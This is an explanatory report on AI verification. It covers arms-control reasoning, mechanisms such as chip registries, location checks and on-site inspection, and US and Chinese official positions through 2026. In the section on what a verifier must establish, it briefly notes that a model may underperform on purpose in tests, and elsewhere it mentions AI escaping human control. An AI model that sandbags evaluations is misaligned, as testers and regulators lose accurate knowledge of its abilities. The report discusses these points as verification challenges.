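# What major states and frontier AI companies have said about AI verification

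## What AI verification means and how to read a stated position

AI verification is when one party checks that another is following a rule about artificial intelligence that both have already accepted. The parties may be two states, or a state and a company. Most proposed rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or limit the computing power ("compute") a developer may use for training.

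Governments began to take a close interest in AI verification in 2023, the year of the first international AI summit. Since then the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the largest AI companies have all addressed it in some way, in statements that range from laws to passing remarks. The technical literature dates from about the same time and borrows heavily from nuclear arms control.

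*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence, though not certainty, that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the RAND think tank, distinguishes verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, looks for breaches of the rules on nuclear material and refers them to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, rather than enforcing the rules itself. So a government that calls for penalties on unsafe AI has not yet said anything about verification.

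### Why rivals want proof

Suppose two states both fear an AI system that helps terrorists build weapons, or one that escapes human control. Baker and colleagues point out that if only one state slows down, it may still face the same hazard from the other's systems, and with a weaker AI industry. Both might therefore prefer joint restraint but refuse to go first. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational even without trust, once each side has enough confidence that the other faces limits too.

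The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put this reasoning into a formal model. One state promises not to arm, and the other offers it better terms in return. If the second state relies on its own intelligence services and sends no inspectors, the deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where

- λ is the chance that a secret arming effort succeeds in a given period
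- τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded
- S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war
- G is what a newly armed cheat gains, compared with its position once the deal has collapsed
- k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future.

The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Better detection raises τ, which makes the deal easier to keep.

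Letting inspectors in everywhere can put a state at risk, because they see more than what they came to count. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. On their reading, Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful naval limits covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements limited only arms that each superpower could monitor on its own. But in a later book on the design of such agreements, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can lead a state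 to accept intensive verification from an adversary it expects to deceive it.

AI fits the pattern awkwardly because a training cluster's size and power use help a monitor, but the cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes all at once. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that someone checking a single training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks lie. Better analytical software finds more violations but also extracts more secrets from harmless data. Daley also draws a lesson from early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

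*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) is more hopeful. It finds that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI could be reduced to a size that nuclear arms control has managed before. That would take substantial work, including secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data, and an incomplete first system whose gaps governments could close quickly. Baker's view that verification could work is compatible with Daley's, which concerns whether anyone would agree that it works well enough.

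### What a verifier must establish

A complete check on large-scale AI has to answer four questions. These are simplified from the framework in Baker and colleagues, which separates what a party declares from what it might hide.

- Which chips exist, and where? Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the facilities of only 15 per cent. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart would therefore follow chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.
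- What did the chips run? An operator can keep a log of its work. A verifier then re-runs random pieces in a data centre that both sides trust, or compares the log with measurements such as power draw. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.
- Which model resulted? The model that testers examined must be the same one that the developer trained and put into service. Secure hardware can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and compare the fingerprints from each stage.
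- How did the model perform in tests? A genuine test of the right model can still mislead. Testers may fail to draw out its full abilities, and the developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose. Scher and Thiergart regard this as a long scientific problem that better security will not solve.

A state that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever question carried the lowest risk of detection. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest answer. If a government speaks favorably about testing models but never mentions searching for undeclared chips, that omission matters, because even excellent tests of declared models won't reveal a hidden one. The framework also covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, so it can miss smaller efforts.

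### Three activities with one vocabulary

Official statements often use the same words (monitoring, testing, tracking, verification itself) for three different activities.

In domestic oversight, a state checks companies under its own law. In export tracking, a state follows the chips its companies sell abroad. In verification between states, governments check one another's compliance with a rule they have agreed on, and only this kind of checking verifies an international agreement.

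The difference shows in the standard of proof. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls (legal limits on selling a technology abroad). They define verification as finding out, with high confidence, whether someone has violated those controls, which are US law and which the buyer's government need not have accepted. They count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more costly, which is a sensible standard for dealing with smugglers. Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a state ready to spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. They want a forbidden training run to take more than a hundred times as long as it otherwise would.

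Smugglers can be resourceful in deceiving inspectors, and a government could presumably do better. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to ship chips to China and set up dummy servers, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspectors' visit.

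Tools developed for one activity can be used in another. Avellar and Grunewald expect that methods built for export controls could later help monitor international agreements, and Scher and Thiergart say that many of their mechanisms would also suit domestic regulation. But a state that consents to one activity has not consented to the others. Demanding location checks on the chips it sells does not commit a state to accept checks on its own chips, and its legal power to compel its companies does not extend to foreign governments.

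### The mechanisms, from least to most intrusive

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, group ten verification mechanisms by whether they need no cooperation, access to a site, or rules about hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research and ranks them by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, including loss of privacy. The mechanisms below are ordered only by how far they let an outsider into what the monitored party would rather keep private.

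| Mechanism | What it reveals | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | A developer's own account of its models and tests | Only what the developer chose to print |
| Incident channel (one government warns another of a serious AI incident) | That something has gone wrong, if the other government reports it | A failure, and perhaps the weakness behind it |
| Exchange of test methods | How the other side looks for dangerous abilities | Gaps in one's own testing |
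| National technical means (satellites, intelligence) | Large data centres, power use, chip shipments | Sites and supply lines, with or without the owner's consent |
| Outside testing (by people who do not work for the developer) | What a particular model can do | Weak safeguards, and the weights too if testers need deep access |
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips, and where | The size and location of a country's compute |
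| Location verification | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Changes in where chips operate |
| On-chip control | What a chip ran; some designs also block forbidden work | Code and data if the security fails, and a switch that an outsider might control |
| Embedded evaluator (an outside evaluator stationed inside a developer) | Unreleased models and daily safety practice | Research plans and trade secrets |
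| On-site inspection | The chips actually present, signs of tampering, staff's own accounts | The whole site, including lawful secret work |

The order is approximate, and reasonable people would rank the middle differently. Avellar and Grunewald rate location verification, which times a chip's replies to servers at known places, as "not invasive", and call on-site inspection "invasive". The government of the country where the chips sit may consider location verification invasive too. National technical means are also hard to place, because they need nobody's permission and so look more hostile than a registry that both sides have agreed to keep.

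The least demanding verification mechanisms are easy to adopt but provide little proof. Scher and Thiergart think developers could report their own test results almost immediately, but that these reports alone would give very little confidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, calls shared approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities one of the most valuable things that talks between Washington and Beijing could produce. But exchanging test methods would do more to build skill than to catch violations, because neither side would learn whether the other had run the tests.

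For reading official positions, the most useful finding is Scher and Thiergart's judgment that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, since most of the technical mechanisms they studied need years of research. If chips cannot yet report their own location securely, inspectors can visit, count them and install cameras. If secure hardware cannot yet guarantee an honest test, inspectors can sit beside the developer's staff while the test runs. Inspectors could also confirm, without seeing any code, that an operator has wired its chips into small groups, of 128 for example, with only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The operator could still use those chips to answer users' text queries, but could not efficiently use them in a large training run.

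They estimated that, as of 2024, a chip registry was less than a year away and location checks were two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in 2026 about checks meant to counter smugglers, think location checks could start in about one year. Their estimate is shorter partly because of progress since 2024 and partly because they assume a different opponent.

This is awkward for diplomacy because the strongest mechanisms that are ready now are mostly intrusive, while the discreet ones mostly need more work. A government that welcomes privacy-preserving technology but rules out inspectors has, for now, chosen a fairly weak form of verification. Researchers seem to recognize this. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, seven included a registry of chip locations, and four included verification built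 into chips.

No single mechanism has to carry the whole load. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four of a verifier's questions by itself:

1. Security features inside AI chips would give the fullest view of what the chips do. Current features are probably open to hacking, and replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.
2. Network taps, separate devices that read the data passing between chips, could go onto existing hardware. The strongest versions would require a redesign of the equipment around the chips.
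3. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, could also go onto existing hardware. They leave a margin of error in which a small violation could hide, and a precise system might need millions of them.
4. Whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, but they depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.
5. Interviews with staff share that simplicity, and fail if staff can lie convincingly.
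6. National intelligence work needs no cooperation, though third parties can seldom check its findings.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. They are stronger because the AI workforce is large. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that these layers may weaken as AI systems take over engineering work. Other surveys divide the field differently, including *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), led from Oxford, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), in which Shih, Song and colleagues distinguish approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

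### How to weigh a statement

A stated position is what a government or company has said or signed in its own name. What outsiders infer that it wants is a separate matter, however plausible the inference. Two scales help in comparing such positions. One grades the form of a statement, from the most binding to the least:

1. Binding law. Officials can enforce it, and repeal takes effort. A bill does not count until it passes.
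2. A signed joint text. Several governments have settled on the same words, often vague ones so that all could sign.
3. An official policy document, such as a strategy or an action plan. The next administration can replace it.
4. A leader's remark, in a speech or an interview. It costs little to make and little to drop.
5. A company promise. The company can withdraw it alone, and it cannot commit a government to anything. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

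Two governments can state their positions in different forms even when they are talking about the same event. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington had issued no parallel statement when the paper was written. The American position on the dialogue therefore had to be pieced together from other sources.

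The other scale grades content, one mechanism at a time:

- Endorsed: the party has named or plainly described the mechanism and backed it for the use in question.
- Compatible with what was said: the party has backed something broader, and the mechanism would fit within it.
- Not addressed: the party has been silent.
- Refused: the party has rejected the mechanism in its own words.

A position needs a grade on both what it endorses and how formally it is stated. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a proposal for the US and China to alert each other to dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). His remark endorses an incident channel, but a remark is near the bottom of the scale of form, and this one does not show what Washington thinks about inspectors.

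Suppose a government's law requires frontier developers to submit each new model to a national testing institute before release, and the government has said nothing about foreign testers. Its position on outside testing by its own institute is "endorsed", in binding law. Its position on outside testing by another country's institute is "not addressed", because the law concerns domestic oversight. If the government then signs a summit declaration that welcomes work with other countries on testing models, its position on foreign testers rises only to "compatible", since the declaration might mean just an exchange of methods. If a minister later declares that no foreign official will ever handle the country's models, the grade becomes "refused", though it rests on a remark that the next minister may drop.

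The testing law is, in a practical sense, a first step towards foreign testers, because the institute, its staff and its legal powers now exist. But a domestic tester reports any weakness it finds in a model to the developer's own government, while a foreign tester might report it to a rival. The law doesn't indicate how the government would weigh that risk.

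## What the United States has said

President Trump's administration argues that the best protection against dangerous AI is for America to lead in AI. It wants the government to test powerful models for threats to national security, with companies cooperating voluntarily. It rejects any international body with authority over AI. Since the spring of 2026, the administration has moved towards closer supervision of American companies, but it still opposes supervision from abroad.

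### The 2023 reporting rule and its end

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

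Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster running at that speed would reach the threshold for models in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, so the two thresholds were likely to apply to many of the same projects.

The rule addressed three of a verifier's four questions: where the chips are, what they ran, and how the model performed in tests. But the companies themselves supplied all of this information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

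Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His signature was enough to end the reporting duty, which had been binding on companies. On January 23 he signed another order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack).

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, attributes the change to different views of the race with China. Biden's officials thought America could lead the race without necessarily winning it. If a race has no visible end, it makes sense to keep an advantage while also working on dangers both countries face. Trump's officials think America can and should win, which means it has more to lose from anything that slows it down. Werbach also thinks the two administrations have more in common on substance than their rhetoric suggests, and that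 concern about catastrophic harm continued under Trump.

### The Action Plan on testing and international bodies

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, subtitled "Winning the Race" and dated July 23, 2025, is the fullest statement of the administration's view. Its case for testing is that American models are the most capable, so the dangers testers find in them preview what rivals will soon have. The government therefore needs to look for those dangers early, even if it does not want to regulate.

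The plan says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks", a passage Bullock (2025) praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*. These risks include cyberattacks and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To address them in American models, the plan calls for evaluating the models in partnership with their developers. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted that the plan assigns this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department.

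The plan recommends that CAISI study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. It also recommends that CAISI look for security flaws and foreign influence where Americans use an adversary's AI in important infrastructure. CAISI can study most leading Chinese models without their developers' cooperation, because anyone can download the weights.

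The plan also recommends that several agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects that matter to national security, a proposal that researchers at the think tank IAPS discussed when the plan came out. This amounts to an official endorsement of national technical means. To enforce export controls, the plan backs location checks on exported chips. Neither measure verifies an agreement, because China has accepted no rule for the United States to check.

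The *AI Action Plan* sharply criticises international bodies but does not call for leaving them. According to WorldECR's *AI ‘Action Plan’ paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025), the plan says that "too many" efforts by groups such as the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. This part of the plan is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", and it recommends that the United States use its position in those bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation. For controls on AI technology, the plan recommends working with groups of allies and advises against relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies.

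### What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does

CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no power to punish anyone. The Commerce Department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, as the newsletter Transformer reported at the time in *The moratorium fight continues*. The department dropped "safety" from the name, but much of the testing work continued.

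That work depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In August 2024, under its old name, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also tests foreign models without any agreement. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American models and were easier to trick into following malicious instructions.

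The Action Plan gave CAISI many more tasks. Curl, who sorted the plan's 125 to 150 recommended actions by agency, lists among them twice-yearly meetings on evaluation, guidelines to help other agencies run their own tests, and technical standards for high-security data centres. CAISI is the American office best placed to discuss test methods with other governments, but the Commerce Department also expects it to represent American interests abroad and guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

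No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could rename the office again or close it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would establish CAISI in statute, with a director who oversees assessments of both American and competitors' AI systems.

### The June 2026 executive order

The administration changed its mind about how much testing was needed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed Washington and led the White House to back some safety measures after all.

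Trump hesitated before signing an executive order seeking government review of AI models. He was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony, saying that day that he wanted to avoid anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over other countries, as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). On June 2 he signed a revised version that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

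The result is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing scheme works in this order:

1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
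3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

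The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, whereas the Action Plan also raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. The order is also more secretive than the plan, because its benchmark is classified and neither the public nor a foreign government can see how demanding it is. The text does not mention CAISI, although the commerce secretary takes part through the director of NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order and argues that people should not have to accept consequential AI outputs purely on faith in institutions.

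The order's voluntary approach does not extend to all of the government's powers. The sentence ruling out licences applies only to that section of the order, and the government can still use other laws. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to Mythos and to a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

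### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what he called self-policing. It commits each company to have internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

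The administration then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. In October the force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

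In early December, the six companies accepted deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. A month later, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

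This is the closest the administration has come to endorsing outside checks on developers across the industry. The check is fairly weak, since each company hires its own auditor and its own board reviews the findings. But the president has backed the idea that a company's claims about its own controls need independent confirmation.

### Three bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to make such checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

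| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised text, November | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who would test | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
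| Who would sit inside companies | No government evaluators | No government evaluators, though Schiff has favoured independent monitors | Government evaluators |
| What the government could block | Dangerous models | Any advanced model without prior approval | Release of models it finds unacceptably dangerous, with emergency powers to halt them |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has changed the most. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, which gave developers different duties depending on their size, including independent audits and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill, noted that this version would have taken precedence over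 new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The July version also allowed the government to suspend a model's development, not just its release.

Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states could add to. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision also added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised bill, but Trahan has said they are still talking.

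Schiff's MONITOR Act would amount to a licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Officially, that practice involves no licences. In September, before announcing the bill, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas on offer and said the law should require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

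The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company can use an unreleased model for research, including work on the next model. The government would set safety standards and could require a developer to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the second power is enough to ban fully automated AI research. The Act's text therefore provides for pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast AI advances.

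The bill's sponsors describe it in more modest terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs stresses civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. Maloy says the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work while leaving room for Utah and other states to act.

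None of this is binding law, and so far these are the positions of individual members of Congress. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would wait 18 months, so even if the president signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. All three bills also concern domestic oversight, so even an American regulator that learned a great deal from evaluators inside OpenAI would learn nothing about foreign developers such as DeepSeek.

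### The refusals of global governance

On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at a UN Security Council debate that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. No senior official has since withdrawn that statement.

The day before, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He was proposing to use AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The speech therefore does not show American support for AI verification in the sense used here. Trump did not explain how the system would work. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention,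 partly because visits might expose secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies.

A year later the United States maintained this refusal, although it had by then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI with China. Kratsios wrote on X in September 2026 that the United States was committed to diplomacy but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and that the United States had asked the G20, the group of major economies that it chaired that year, not to govern AI.

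Trump's own remarks are looser. On September 24, the day he received President Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as paraphrased in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, he called for cooperation on super intelligence. Both accounts can be accurate, since a leader can want cooperation and oppose global rules, but each side evidently publicised the part it preferred.

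### How far the refusal reaches

Taken literally, these statements reject global institutions and global regulation. On the scale used here, the United States has therefore refused a standing global authority. None of the statements mentions mutual inspection, in which two states accept the same rule and check each other's compliance.

Some evidence supports this narrow reading of the refusal. Kratsios endorsed diplomacy in the same post in which he ruled out global governance. The White House has accepted a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which needs no international body. Trump's proposal on biological weapons suggests that he does not object in principle to verifying a treaty, even a multilateral one. And the Action Plan criticizes "too many" international efforts, not all of them.

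The narrow reading has a serious weakness. Countries can check each other only if they have agreed on a rule, and the administration's main objection to rules does not depend on who enforces them. Trump hesitated over a voluntary domestic scheme because it might make America lose its lead. A treaty with China that capped training compute would threaten that lead more, even if it created no new organisation and involved no UN officials. By the administration's own reasoning, the refusal probably extends to any rule that would slow American companies, at least while officials believe that America is winning.

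It need not extend to rules that place little burden on the leading country. The US government already wants developers to test for dangerous cyber abilities. If both countries promised to run such tests before release, American companies would be doing roughly what their government already encourages, and verifying the promise could be compatible with what officials have said. Werbach lists shared assessment methods among the areas where the two countries could work together. One obstacle, which the United States recently created, is that officials can't share a classified benchmark with Beijing. It would be easier to start with CAISI's unclassified work.

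Outside experts disagree about whether the talks with China should aim for rules. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much. They want each side to share its test methods and safeguards and then do what it judges best. Their approach would leave nothing to verify, since neither side's restraint would depend on the other's. The White House has described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which is much closer to their model than to McGuire's.

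The bills in Congress could change this calculation. If the SAFE AI Act became law and the government used it to limit how fast American developers advance, those developers would have to slow down regardless of what China did. The argument from leadership would then start to favour mutual checks, because Washington would want proof that Chinese developers were slowing down too.

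## What China has said

China's government says that AI must stay under human control, that all states should have an equal part in making the rules, and that no country should use safety as a pretext for denying others the technology. It favours testing and monitoring AI systems, and its own rules require many companies to submit their models for review. Its main international texts do not address whether one state should inspect another.

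### The case in Beijing's own terms

President Xi Jinping announced China's basic position, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text, and a few days later China's Permanent Representative to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023* (2023).

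In the Initiative, China asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. However, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese "safety assessment" may test for weapons knowledge, software flaws or forbidden political content.

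China bases its case for the United Nations on equality. In the Initiative, it says that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have the same right to develop and use AI, and it supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern the technology. Two years later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), also from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for taking the UN "as the main channel" and backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Xi has warned that leaving poorer countries behind would create a "new historical injustice".

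China's support for a UN institution is close to the opposite of the American refusal of global governance, but it doesn't imply support for UN inspectors. China also wants decisions by consensus and respect for national sovereignty, and under a consensus rule any state, including China, could block checks it found too intrusive. Still, China's attachment to sovereignty doesn't rule out inspections. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has let international inspectors into its chemical plants ever since.

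The third part of China's case is an objection to countries being denied technology. In the Initiative, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures". The main target is fairly clearly the United States. In July 2026 Xi objected to "overstretching" national security, and *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reported this as a complaint about American curbs on sharing technology.

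China's objection to US export controls also applies to some forms of verification. The US wants location checks on AI chips to enforce those controls. If China considers the controls illegitimate, it has no reason to help enforce them, whatever it thinks of location checks in general. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

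### Testing, monitoring and traceability in the texts

China's most detailed treatment of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Two bodies under the CAC released it on September 15, 2025: TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency centre. Experts from universities and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is not binding, but as Sheehan and Singer observe, China tends to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after the release, TC260 was looking for organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

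The Framework is broader than its 2024 predecessor. It warns that terrorists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and proposes leaving such sensitive material out of training data. It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

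The table lists the Framework alongside China's other main texts. The last is the 2026 agreement that created the World AI Cooperation Organization. Magliveras, a professor of international law, has summarised the agreement article by article (2026).

| Text | Testing | Monitoring | Traceability | Checks by another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | The same phrase | Not addressed |
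| Action Plan, July 2025 | "a risk testing and evaluation system"; "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" | Shared information on risks and threats | "traceability management systems for AI services" | Not addressed |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 (from Sheehan and Singer) | "establishing an AI safety assessment system" | Shared information on threats as they emerge | Labels on AI-generated content | No groundwork for a specific agreement |
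| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 (from Magliveras) | No testing role, though members would coordinate technical standards | None among its functions | None among its functions | None among its functions |

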